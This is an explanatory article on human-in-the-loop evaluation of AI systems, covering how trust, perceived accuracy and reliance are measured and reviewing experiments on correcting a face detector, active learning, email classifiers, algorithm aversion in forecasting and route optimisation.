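# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of AI systems: effects of human feedback on trust, accuracy and deferral

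## The human's roles, and how trust, accuracy and reliance are measured

Human-in-the-loop evaluation measures an artificial intelligence (AI) system together with the people who use it. A person is "in the loop" when they advise the system or correct, approve or replace its output, either while it is in use or while developers are training it. Examples are a radiologist who reads a scan with a program's suggested diagnosis beside it, and a bank clerk who corrects a fraud filter that has blocked an honest customer. Researchers study how accurate the final decisions are. They also study how the arrangement affects the person's opinion of the system and whether the person follows it when they should.

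Most headline scores for AI systems come from static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that the system works through with no user present. These tests are cheap and fast, and anyone can repeat them, but they measure the AI alone, while a person often makes the decision that matters. For example, knowing that a program reads 90% of scans correctly is not enough to tell whether it will improve a doctor's diagnoses or worsen them because the doctor stops looking closely.

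Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that standalone tests of an AI and tests of a human-AI team measure different things, and that AI researchers often treat standalone performance as the only thing worth measuring. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which raising an AI's solo accuracy could lower the team's results, because people found the more complex model hard to predict. Team tests are harder to run, since researchers have to recruit participants and get ethical approval, and a study can take months where a benchmark takes hours. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and propose standalone benchmarks for screening, simulated users while a design is still changing, and real participants for systems close to deployment. The simulated users are usually language models, and the paper concedes that they probably underrepresent fatigue,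 bias and the variety of real people. The paper supports its larger claim, that benchmarks push developers towards replacing workers, more with argument than with measurement, but its narrower point about what a standalone score measures doesn't depend on that claim.

### Correcting, deciding and taking over

A person can correct the system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), participants saw photographs in which a face detector had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. They deleted boxes that held no face and drew boxes around faces the detector had missed. Information that a person gives a system about its output is user feedback, and it is corrective feedback when the output has one right answer, as a face box does. A rating of a film recommendation is also user feedback, but it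 isn't corrective because it reports the person's taste.

A person can also make the final choice after the AI proposes an answer. This is by far the most common arrangement in the laboratory. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that in more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

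In deferral, the system decides most cases itself and hands the rest to a person. The rule for choosing which cases to hand over typically compares the system's chance of error with the person's.

These roles give people different views of the same system. Someone who corrects errors spends most of their effort on the errors. Someone who receives deferred cases may see only those that are hard for the system, which are a poor sample for judging the whole system. Someone who decides with advice often doesn't learn whether the advice was right unless the experimenter provides outcome feedback (information about how a decision turned out). A finding about one role therefore may not apply to another.

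### Trust, perceived accuracy and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed decades of work on autopilots, factory controllers and human relationships. Much of the later research uses its definition of trust, the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could lose something. The agent can be a machine or another person.

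Lee and See treat trust as an attitude. They borrowed a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived accuracy, the share of outputs that a person believes the system gets right, is one of the beliefs that shape trust. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, which is whether the person accepts, changes or ignores an output.

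Researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the system was reliable, that its outputs matched those of a highly competent person, and that its workings were easy to follow, then combined the ratings into one score. Other studies use a longer scale of 12 items. To measure perceived accuracy in the same experiment, participants estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage after each round of images, and the researchers compared the estimate with the true figure. A participant who says 70% when the system was right 80% of the time has an error of −10 percentage points. Trust scores can't be checked this way, because nobody can say what score out of seven a system with 80% accuracy deserves.

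Reliance requires watching what people do. If the task is a choice between answers, researchers count how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer after first giving a different one. If the task is a numerical estimate, they can compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A person who values a house at 200,000, gets an estimate of 240,000 from the AI and settles on 210,000 has moved a quarter of the way toward that estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25.

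The three measures tend to move together, but not always. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) summarises several experiments which found that people rely more on a system when they are told, or observe, that it is more accurate. Two people who both put a system's accuracy at 80% can still trust it differently, because one of them finds the remaining errors baffling or has more to lose from them. According to Lee and See, whether trust leads to reliance depends on workload, confidence in one's own skill, whether there is time to switch the automation on, and whether the effort outweighs the benefit. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier studies that people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

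People's trust in an AI is only loosely connected to how much they rely on it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), the correlation between participants' trust in the AI and their tendency to follow its recommendation was 0.425, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.181, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in how much people followed the advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

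Confusing trust with reliance can make studies seem to contradict each other when they don't. Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies of whether explaining an AI's output raises trust. One defined trust as the percentage of predictions that people followed, and found that explanations raised it. The other used a survey and found no change. Both results could be correct, since the first study measured reliance and the second measured trust.

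### Good and bad reliance, and what the team gains

More reliance is not necessarily better, because people can over-rely on a system by accepting a wrong output or under-rely on it by rejecting a right one. Lee and See describe examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

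An invented example makes the bookkeeping clear. Suppose a task has two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer lands on the right one. Over 100 cases a person working alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80 right. When the person decides with the AI's advice, the cases fall out like this:

| | Advice accepted | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | Appropriate reliance: 70 | Under-reliance: 10 |
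| AI wrong (20 cases) | Over-reliance: 14 | Appropriate rejection: 6 |

The final decision is right in 70 + 6 = 76 cases, so team accuracy is 76%. The person accepted the advice 84 times. That count alone is nearly useless for judging the arrangement, because someone who accepted all 80 right answers and only 4 of the wrong ones would also have accepted 84 times but reached 96% accuracy.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. This imbalance matters because a warning label that made people reject everything the AI suggested would eliminate over-reliance, and would therefore appear successful in a study that measured only over-reliance.

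The table doesn't show why a person accepted a right answer. They may have weighed the advice well, or may have held the same view before seeing it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies asked people to decide first, then showed them the advice and let them revise their answer. Researchers can then count how often, when the person and the AI disagreed, the person switched to a right answer or rejected a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people can do this.

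Two further measures compare the team with its members. Write *H* for the accuracy of the human alone, *A* for the AI alone and *T* for the team:

augmentation = *T* − *H*

synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *A*)

Augmentation is how much better the team does than the person alone. Synergy is how much better the team does than its better member alone. In the invented example, augmentation is 76 − 70 = +6 points and synergy is 76 − 80 = −4 points. Synergy is negative because, as the table shows, the person corrected 6 cases that the AI had wrong but got 10 wrong that the AI had right.

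Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone reached 55% accuracy, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Augmentation (the gain over people alone) was +14 points, while synergy (the gain over the better of the two alone) was −4, so the same result can be accurately reported as a gain or a loss. Augmentation is the relevant figure if law or safety requires a human decision, and synergy is more relevant if the organisation is free to automate completely. Even then, average accuracy may be too crude a measure, because a person who lowers it slightly but catches the rare disastrous error may be worth keeping.

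### Reading the experiments

Many experiments on these questions are between-subjects, meaning that each participant uses only one version of the system and the researchers compare the groups. Honeycutt and colleagues chose this design because a participant who had already used one version would judge the next against it. Ideally, participants are assigned to versions at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and by the version they used. Because people vary a great deal, these experiments need many participants to distinguish the effect of the version from differences between people. In a within-subjects comparison, researchers measure the same person several times, for example after each round of a task.

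To judge whether luck could explain a difference, researchers compute a *p* value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions had the same effect and the test's other assumptions held. By convention, they call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common misreading the idea that a *p* of 0.01 means there is a 1% chance that the effect is absent. The *p* value cannot be the probability that there is no effect, because its calculation assumes there is none.

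A statistically significant effect also isn't necessarily large, since a big enough experiment will detect a trivial one. To judge how large an effect is, readers need an effect size, which Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls the most important outcome of an empirical study. Two kinds of effect size come up repeatedly in this field.

Eta squared is the share of the variation in a measurement that is associated with what the experimenters changed. In the 2020 face-detection experiment, it was 0.049 for trust and 0.035 for perceived accuracy. Whether participants corrected the system therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in their trust scores, and the rest reflected chance and other differences between people. The psychology paper *Associative memory advantage in grapheme-color synesthetes* gives a common rule of thumb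 for partial eta squared, a close variant, in which 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. By that standard, both effects fall between small and medium.

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread among individuals:

*g* = *J* × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the size of an effect. If people with the AI average 76%, people without it average 70%, and the standard deviation is 12 points, the uncorrected value is 6/12, or 0.5. With 20 people in each group, *J* is about 0.98 and *g* is 0.49. Researchers usually call a *g* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because *g* has no units, Vaccaro and colleagues could use it to combine studies that scored accuracy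 with studies that scored error or quality.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that a non-significant result may mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment was too insensitive to detect one, and that the *p* value cannot distinguish the two. Suppose that correcting a system lowers its perceived accuracy by 5 points, that individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that each group has 25 people. An experiment of that size would reach significance only about one time in five, even though the effect is real.

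A confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is more informative here. Many of the statisticians and journal editors surveyed in *Beyond the p Value Dichotomy* want researchers to report one with every effect size. If the invented experiment observed a 3-point drop, its 95% interval would run from roughly a 12-point drop to a 6-point rise, which is too wide to rule out an effect.

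The significance threshold can also mislead, because a slight change in *p* can decide whether a result counts as a finding. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, compared people who corrected face boxes with people who only marked each image as right or wrong. They reported *p* = 0.050 for the difference in perceived accuracy and classed it as not significant.

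## Correcting a face detector: trust fell whether or not accuracy rose

In a face-detection experiment that Honeycutt and colleagues published in October 2020, participants who corrected the detector trusted it less than participants who only marked its output as right or wrong, and they also thought it less accurate. The researchers found no sign that a steady rise in the detector's accuracy prevented this. They had expected that correcting an AI system would raise people's trust in it, provided that the system then improved, because people who use software often want to correct its mistakes and people tend to trust a decision more when they have had a say in it.

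### What research on teams predicted

The expectation came from two studies of how people treat one another. Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995) found that members of decision-making teams trusted a leader more when the leader actively considered their input, and were more confident that the team had decided correctly. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996) found that people trusted a decision procedure more, and thought it fairer, when they could give input to it. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, both studies also found that giving input lowered trust when the people in charge ignored it.

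This suggests that users' trust in software should depend on what happens after they correct it. Corrections seem to have an effect if a detector improves after each round, and seem wasted if it stays the same or gets worse. Honeycutt and colleagues predicted that, compared with people who gave no corrections, people who corrected an improving detector would trust it more and people who corrected a static or worsening one would trust it less.

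The analogy with teams is loose. A leader who takes up a suggestion shows respect for the person who made it, and team members usually have a stake in what the team decides. Someone paid to draw boxes around strangers' faces probably has little stake in where the boxes go. But the prediction was reasonable, and the researchers stated it clearly enough for the experiment to show that it was wrong.

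### Ninety photographs and a scripted detector

Participants looked at 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. Each round contained 20 pictures of people and 10 of other things, such as animals or empty scenery. The researchers simulated the detector by placing the boxes by hand. About half of the errors they planted were boxes on things that weren't faces, and the rest were faces with no box. They chose faces because anyone can tell whether a box is in the right place.

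All participants marked each output as right or wrong. One group also had to correct the wrong ones. The researchers told this group that the system would use their corrections to update itself before the next round, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The other group couldn't correct the outputs, and the researchers told them their answers would go to the research team at the end.

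Each participant saw one of three versions of the detector, which differed only in when the errors came:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising accuracy | 70% (9 errors) | 80% (6 errors) | 90% (3 errors) | 18 |
| Constant accuracy | 80% (6 errors) | 80% (6 errors) | 80% (6 errors) | 18 |
| Falling accuracy | 90% (3 errors) | 80% (6 errors) | 70% (9 errors) | 18 |

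Everyone therefore saw 18 errors in 90 images. This is the best feature of the design, because nobody had more reason than anybody else to think the detector was bad overall.

The researchers recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded four who accurately judged less than 75% of either the correct outputs or the errors, leaving 153 participants, about 25 for each combination of group and version. Sessions took about 14 minutes. Participants estimated the system's accuracy after each round and rated three trust statements at the end. They also rated how much the system had changed over the rounds. Those who made corrections rated a fourth statement, that the system correctly used the information they entered.

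### Lower trust, although people noticed the improvement

The people who made corrections estimated the detector's accuracy to be lower (*F*(1,147) = 6.99, *p* < 0.01, eta squared = 0.035). The *F* statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within each group, and is typically near 1 if only chance is involved. The numbers in brackets depend on how many groups and participants were compared.

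Their trust was also lower (*F*(1,147) = 7.61, *p* < 0.01, eta squared = 0.049). With groups of this size, the gap is about 0.45 standard deviations. If trust scores are normally distributed, there is about a 62% chance that a randomly chosen person from the group that made no corrections would trust the detector more than one from the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The researchers measured trust only once, after the last round, so "trust fell" means it was lower in one group than in the other. Their data don't show whether any participant came to trust the detector less over the rounds.

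The researchers did not detect an effect of the accuracy trend on trust, even though participants noticed the trend. Which version they saw accounted for about 40% of the variation in how much they thought the system had changed (eta squared 0.405). People who saw rising accuracy rated the change 1.37 standard deviations more favourably than people who saw constant accuracy, who in turn rated it about half a standard deviation more favourably than those who saw a decline. Making corrections had no significant effect on these ratings.

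People's percentage estimates followed the changes in accuracy less closely. If the estimates had moved exactly in step with the true accuracy, their errors would have followed the same pattern in all three versions, but the patterns differed (eta squared 0.108). So people could tell which way accuracy was going but couldn't judge well how much it had changed.

The fourth statement, that the system used their input correctly, bears most directly on the prediction from teams. Among people who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise agreed with it more strongly than those who saw accuracy stay constant, by about 0.73 standard deviations, so they had some sense that their corrections were working. In the team studies, feeling heard came with more trust, but here the researchers detected no such gain.

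People who saw accuracy fall did not differ significantly from either of the other groups on this statement, which is surprising if people take a decline as a sign that their feedback was ignored. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that these participants, who had nine errors to correct in the last round, still had a fresh memory of giving a lot of feedback when they answered the final questionnaire. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the data.

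The experiment didn't detect an effect of accuracy, but with about 25 people in each combination, it wasn't sensitive to differences between versions. In the version whose accuracy rose, a comparison of people who did and didn't make corrections would have an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the true gap were around 0.8 standard deviations, nearly twice the gap in the experiment as a whole. The data count against the predicted reversal, or at least a large one, but they are much weaker evidence that trust fell by the same amount in all three versions.

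### Memorable errors or a tedious task

Honeycutt and colleagues explain the fall in trust mainly by what participants remembered. Participants in the correcting group only had to confirm the detector's correct outputs, but had to delete or draw a box when it was wrong. They therefore spent a disproportionate share of their time and effort on the 18 errors, and may have remembered them better than the 72 correct outputs. More failures would then have come to mind when they later judged the detector.

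The paper also raises a rival explanation, that correcting the detector was a nuisance. Redrawing boxes takes longer than clicking "wrong", and only the participants who redrew them had to sit through the 45-second waits. Those who found the session tedious may have given the system lower ratings on the questionnaire as a result.

The accuracy estimates slightly favour the memory explanation. Irritation more obviously explains a poor rating than a belief that the system got 70% of images right when it got 80%. This is weak evidence, though, because an annoyed person might still give a low number out of spite or carelessness. It seems unlikely that the other group overlooked the errors, since everybody had to mark every image and the researchers removed those who did it badly.

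A better test of the memory explanation would be to ask participants how many errors they remembered seeing, or to show them earlier images again and check whether they recognised the failures more readily than the successes. Another would be to give the comparison group an equally tedious task unrelated to errors. The 2020 experiment did none of these, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Separate evidence suggests that particular errors can reduce trust far out of proportion to their number. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, with labels supposedly from an AI classifier. Participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for threats or social media moderators protecting teenagers. They said whether they agreed with each label and then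 learned the right answer. Some saw no errors, while the others saw one false alarm about a harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had already judged which false alarms were severe and which were mild.

Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, came out as follows:

| | Error first | Error at random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
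| Severe error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, even though the classifier had been right 13 times in a row. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." A mild error made almost no difference, wherever it came. This may help explain why the accuracy trend had so little effect in the face-detection experiment. Missing a face in a stock photograph is a very mild error, so it might not matter much if more of these errors come towards the end of the session.

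The results are less certain than they look in the table. The two no-error groups differ by 0.14 points although neither saw an error, which gives some idea of how much these averages can vary by chance. The differences between individual conditions were significant only in the military setting. When Freel and colleagues left out the no-error groups, severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that they interacted weakened to *p* = 0.08. They also report a partial eta squared of 0.04 for severity, but the sums of squares in their appendix give about 0.01, so the overall effect of severity was probably small.

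Nobody in this experiment corrected anything, either. The experiment supports the general idea that people judge a system by the errors they remember, but it doesn't show that correcting an ordinary error makes people remember it.

### What the face-detection experiment can support

The participants' corrections did not cause the rise in accuracy. For some purposes this is a strength, since a real learning system would have shown different errors to different people and spoiled the comparison. But a person who deletes boxes from three statues might expect the detector to stop putting boxes on statues. In the experiment, the overall error rate changed by a fixed amount, regardless of which mistakes the person corrected. A system that visibly learned from its user might have earned the trust that the team studies predicted.

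The two groups also differed in more than one way. One group repaired errors, believed that the system was learning from them, and had to wait between rounds. The other did none of this. The lower trust could have come from the work of correcting or from the belief that the system was learning, which might have raised expectations that the detector then failed to meet. (In their 2026 extension, Honeycutt and colleagues varied correcting and belief separately, and found a significant effect only for correcting.)

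Participants also had to check every output and correct every error they saw. This is closer to paid data labelling than to ordinary product use, where most people correct a photo app or a spam filter when they feel like it. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that optional feedback might affect trust differently, and other researchers have found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can adjust its output.

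The researchers measured trust with only three statements, which they chose from Madsen and Gregor's longer questionnaire for decision-support systems because they suited a face detector best. Two of the statements, on reliability and on matching a highly competent person, are close to questions about accuracy. The lower trust scores may therefore partly repeat the lower accuracy estimates, so the two should not count as independent findings. The participants also had nothing to lose if the detector was wrong, while Lee and See's definition of trust involves something at stake.

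The most important gap for practical purposes is that the study didn't test reliance, since no participant had to decide whether to use the detector's output. Honeycutt and colleagues warn that distrust could lead people to fall back on their own judgement when the machine's is better, and cite a case in which train operators switched off alarms they distrusted and accidents increased. But a difference of half a standard deviation on a questionnaire doesn't establish that correcting a system would have such effects.

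### When the system asks only about hard cases

Another experiment from 2020 did measure how people behaved afterwards. It concerned active learning, in which the system being trained selects the examples that a person should label. The system usually selects the examples it is least certain about, because those labels improve it the most, but this means the person sees the system at its worst.

For *In Automation We Trust* (2020), Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues asked 605 people to help train a program that told two breeds of dog apart. As in the face-detection study, the program did not actually learn. The researchers had first asked other people to classify the photographs, many of them deliberately pixelated, and used the share who classified each one correctly as the program's "confidence". If 75% of people classified a photograph correctly, the program had a 75% chance of labelling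 it correctly.

Each participant checked 25 of the program's labels in a training phase. Some saw only low-confidence photographs and some only high-confidence ones. Others saw a mixture, in random order or sorted by confidence. A progress bar then ran for about ten seconds to suggest that the program was updating. Participants next went through another 25 photographs, drawn from the same mixture for everyone, and could keep or change each label.

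Participants who had trained on low-confidence photographs changed 22% of the labels in this second phase. Those who had trained on high-confidence photographs changed 11%, and the three mixed groups changed 17% to 18%. Trust at the end was lowest after low-confidence training, averaging 3.98 on a seven-point scale, and highest after high-confidence training, averaging 4.87. The low-confidence group also rated the program as more deceptive. Iuzzolino and colleagues had tried seven ways of displaying the program's confidence, from no display to elaborate plots, and found that these mattered much less than the choice of photographs.

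All of these participants believed that they were training the program, so that belief alone can't explain the differences between groups. People who saw low-confidence photographs also saw more wrong labels, so they reasonably concluded that the program was poor, though their sample was unrepresentative. A difference in errors can't explain the face-detection result, because both groups there saw the same number. A real system that asks its users to correct only its most doubtful outputs could plausibly have both problems.

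Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest asking people about a mix of easy and hard cases, as a compromise between preserving trust and training the system. Easy cases alone would teach the system little, because it already gets them right. Mixing reduced the loss of trust in their data, but the program never learned from the feedback, so they couldn't measure how much the easy cases would reduce its training value.

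It also isn't clear that more trust would have been better here. People had classified the photographs correctly about 78% of the time, so if the test photographs were typical, roughly a fifth of the program's labels were wrong. Participants who changed only 11% of the labels must then have left around half of the errors in place, even if every change was right. The suspicious group changed 22%, which is close to that error rate. But the number of changes doesn't show whether people changed the incorrect labels, and on badly blurred photographs they may often have replaced a correct label with an incorrect one.

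## Sorting email and forecasting test scores: experiments in which control raised trust

People often think better of an imperfect system when they have some control over it. In three sets of experiments, letting people correct a system or change its output raised their trust in it, made them more willing to use it, or helped them tell a good system from a mediocre one. In the face-detection experiment, people who made corrections trusted the detector less. These findings may not conflict, because the experiments gave people different kinds of control and didn't all measure the same thing.

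### Teaching an email classifier

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to imagine they had to sort their boss's email. A program had labelled each message as about hockey or baseball. Participants reviewed 20 of these labels and then judged whether the program would be worth using.

The researchers ran two experiments with 180 people each. For the first, they trained the program on 16 emails, and it classified 76.5% of a large test set correctly. For the second, they trained it on 200, which raised its accuracy to 94.4%. Participants saw the weaker program make five errors in 20 emails and the stronger one make two.

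Half of the participants in each experiment saw an explanation of every label, which highlighted the three words that had most influenced the program. Within each half, a third gave the program no feedback, a third told it the right label for each email, and a third told it which three words they would use to classify each email and which sport those words belonged to. The researchers said that the program would take in this feedback once the participant had finished all 20 emails, but it never did so during the session.

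With the weak program, people who gave either kind of feedback were less frustrated than people who gave none, and they trusted the program more (*F*(2,172) = 4.27, *p* = 0.015). Explanations lowered trust. A program trained on 16 emails often relies on irrelevant words, and the highlighting showed this to users. One participant complained, "I don't think it highlighted the best words in many cases."

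The data didn't clearly support Smith-Renner and colleagues' hypothesis that explanations frustrate people mainly when they can see a flaw but can't fix it. Explanations without feedback produced the worst experience, but explanations seemed to worsen it, and feedback to improve it, independently of each other. Participants' comments suggested that the program's poor quality frustrated them more than being unable to fix it.

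The gain in trust among people who corrected labels is striking because they did hardly any extra work. Every participant, including those who gave the program no feedback, told the researchers what each email was about. The main difference was that some participants also told the program and believed it would learn. In the face-detection experiment, by contrast, participants who made corrections had to redraw boxes and wait.

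People who suggested words to the weak program trusted it more than people who gave no feedback did, but rated it as less able to distinguish the two sports. The perceived accuracy result therefore agrees with the face-detection experiment, and only the trust result conflicts with it. If the researchers had asked only about accuracy, their first experiment might have seemed to support the claim that giving feedback makes people think worse of a system.

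With the strong program, by contrast, neither feedback nor explanations had a significant overall effect on trust, but their combination did. People who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the program less than people who neither suggested words nor saw an explanation. The paper's discussion says their trust fell relative to people who suggested words and did see explanations, but that comparison was not among the significant ones.

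Participants' focus on errors doesn't easily explain this loss of trust, because they suggested three words for every email, including the 18 that the program had sorted correctly as well as the two it had got wrong. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may dislike giving detailed help without knowing why the program needs it. That seems plausible for a program that is already right nine times in ten, but the experiment didn't test it.

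### Expecting a program to improve by itself

Many participants expected the program to get better whether or not they had taught it anything. With the weak program, 76% of those who suggested words expected it to do better on new emails, as did 59% of those who corrected labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback. The researchers also asked participants how the program would now label an email it had earlier misclassified. Of those who had given no feedback, 53% thought it would get the answer right, and only 13% explained that the program would stay the same because it had nothing to learn from. One participant wrote that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms."

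The expectation was reasonable for people who had given feedback. When the researchers applied each participant's feedback to the weak program after the experiment, corrected labels raised its accuracy to 83.6% on average, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. The strong program had little room to improve and gained only 0.7 points from labels and 1.4 from words.

These expectations make the trust scores harder to interpret. People who gave feedback filled in the questionnaire believing that the program had just learned from them, but they saw no further labels that could have disappointed them. They may have been rating an imagined, improved program, while many of the others rated the one they had seen. In the face-detection experiment, participants saw the detector keep making mistakes after each supposed update. Inviting feedback may raise trust at first, and later errors may then reduce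 it, but neither experiment measured trust both before and after an update.

The accuracy of the systems is a less promising explanation for the conflict. The face detector was right 80% of the time on average. That is much closer to the accuracy of the weak email program than to that of the strong one, and the weak program was the one where feedback raised trust.

### Algorithm aversion

The second body of evidence comes from forecasting, where people have been reluctant to use statistical formulas even though the formulas have often beaten human judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people were especially likely to avoid an algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion and traced it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who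 makes the same mistake.

In the 2015 experiments, most people who knew nothing about the algorithm's performance chose to use it, so the term does not mean a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that later writers have still cited the 2015 paper as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general.

Nearly every forecasting algorithm makes errors, so people who reject an algorithm after seeing it err will reject almost all of them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts.

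Participants estimated how 20 real American high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. They gave each rank as a percentile, so a student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70% of students. A statistical model built on data from thousands of students could also forecast these percentiles. The researchers told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid them more the closer their official forecasts were to the students' actual percentiles.

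Before starting, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. The groups differed in what they could do with the model's forecasts if they chose them. The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 288 people and the second online with 816. These were the shares who chose the model:

| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Laboratory | Online |
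|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

The amount of control made little difference. Nearly as many people chose to use the algorithm when they could adjust each forecast by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust it by 10, even though 2 percentiles can't do much about an average error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues had reasoned that people might accept an imperfect algorithm if they could reduce its errors. The online results suggest that having some control over the forecast mattered more than having enough to fix it. People who could move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.33 on average.

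This preference for control also applies to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, the researchers offered participants forecasts from either the algorithm or another person. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person from 21% to 41%.

### What control did to the forecasts

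In both experiments, people who could change the model's forecasts ended up with smaller errors than people who could only accept or reject them. Their errors were smaller because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did, and not because of the changes they made.

A third experiment, run online with 818 people, separated these effects. In the first round of ten forecasts, participants had no choice of method. The researchers assigned half to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter to adjust them freely. People who adjusted freely made significantly larger errors than people who couldn't adjust at all (*p* = 0.021). Those with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the unaltered model. Control had improved accuracy in the earlier experiments because many people would otherwise have ignored the model,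 but it reduced accuracy slightly here, where the alternative was compulsory use of the model.

After the first round, participants learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. More than 80% of each group still chose to use the model in some way. The average errors in the second round were:

| Method chosen | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
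| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

Limited adjustment beat people's own forecasts by 6.6 percentiles, but it beat the unchanged model by only 0.3, a difference well within what chance could produce. In the terms used for teams, this is augmentation without clear synergy. People chose their own methods, so some of the differences in the table could reflect who chose which method. However, the researchers also varied which kind of adjustment people could choose, and those offered the limited kind made smaller errors overall than those offered the unlimited kind, which supports setting a limit.

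After the first round, people who had adjusted the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who hadn't, though not significantly more confident that it had performed well. Those who could adjust forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust them freely. When choosing a method for the second round, 30% of the people who had adjusted forecasts opted to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it.

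This could mean that having control made people think more highly of the model. At the end of the experiment, those who had adjusted forecasts also rated the model's accuracy higher relative to their own. But they may instead have become humbler about their own judgement. People in the group without control hadn't made any forecasts in the first round, so they had received no evidence of how bad their judgement was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference.

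Participants in these experiments had no information about the students that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues note that a forecaster with important extra information may improve on a model by making large changes, and a tight limit on changes would then do harm. They also call for tests with professional forecasters, since their own participants were laboratory volunteers and online workers.

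### Judging a route by trying to improve it

Raising trust helps only if the system is trustworthy. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, studied calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches what a system can do. They used optimisation software that searched for the routes with the shortest total driving distance that still got electricians to customers at the agreed times.

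In this task, people can easily compare two solutions, because the shorter one is better, but can't easily tell whether a much better solution exists. The researchers could therefore vary the software's quality without making its faults obvious. They gave participants a good solver, whose routes were close to the best possible, and a poor one, whose routes were 30% longer.

In the first study, 28 people rated both solvers, with and without a display of the search in progress. The display showed each improved solution as the solver found it, and a line chart of the falling distance. Without the display, people recognised that the good solver was better, and only five trusted the poor one more. With it, 13 did, and average ratings of the two solvers were almost identical. People who knew something about optimisation or route planning were also misled.

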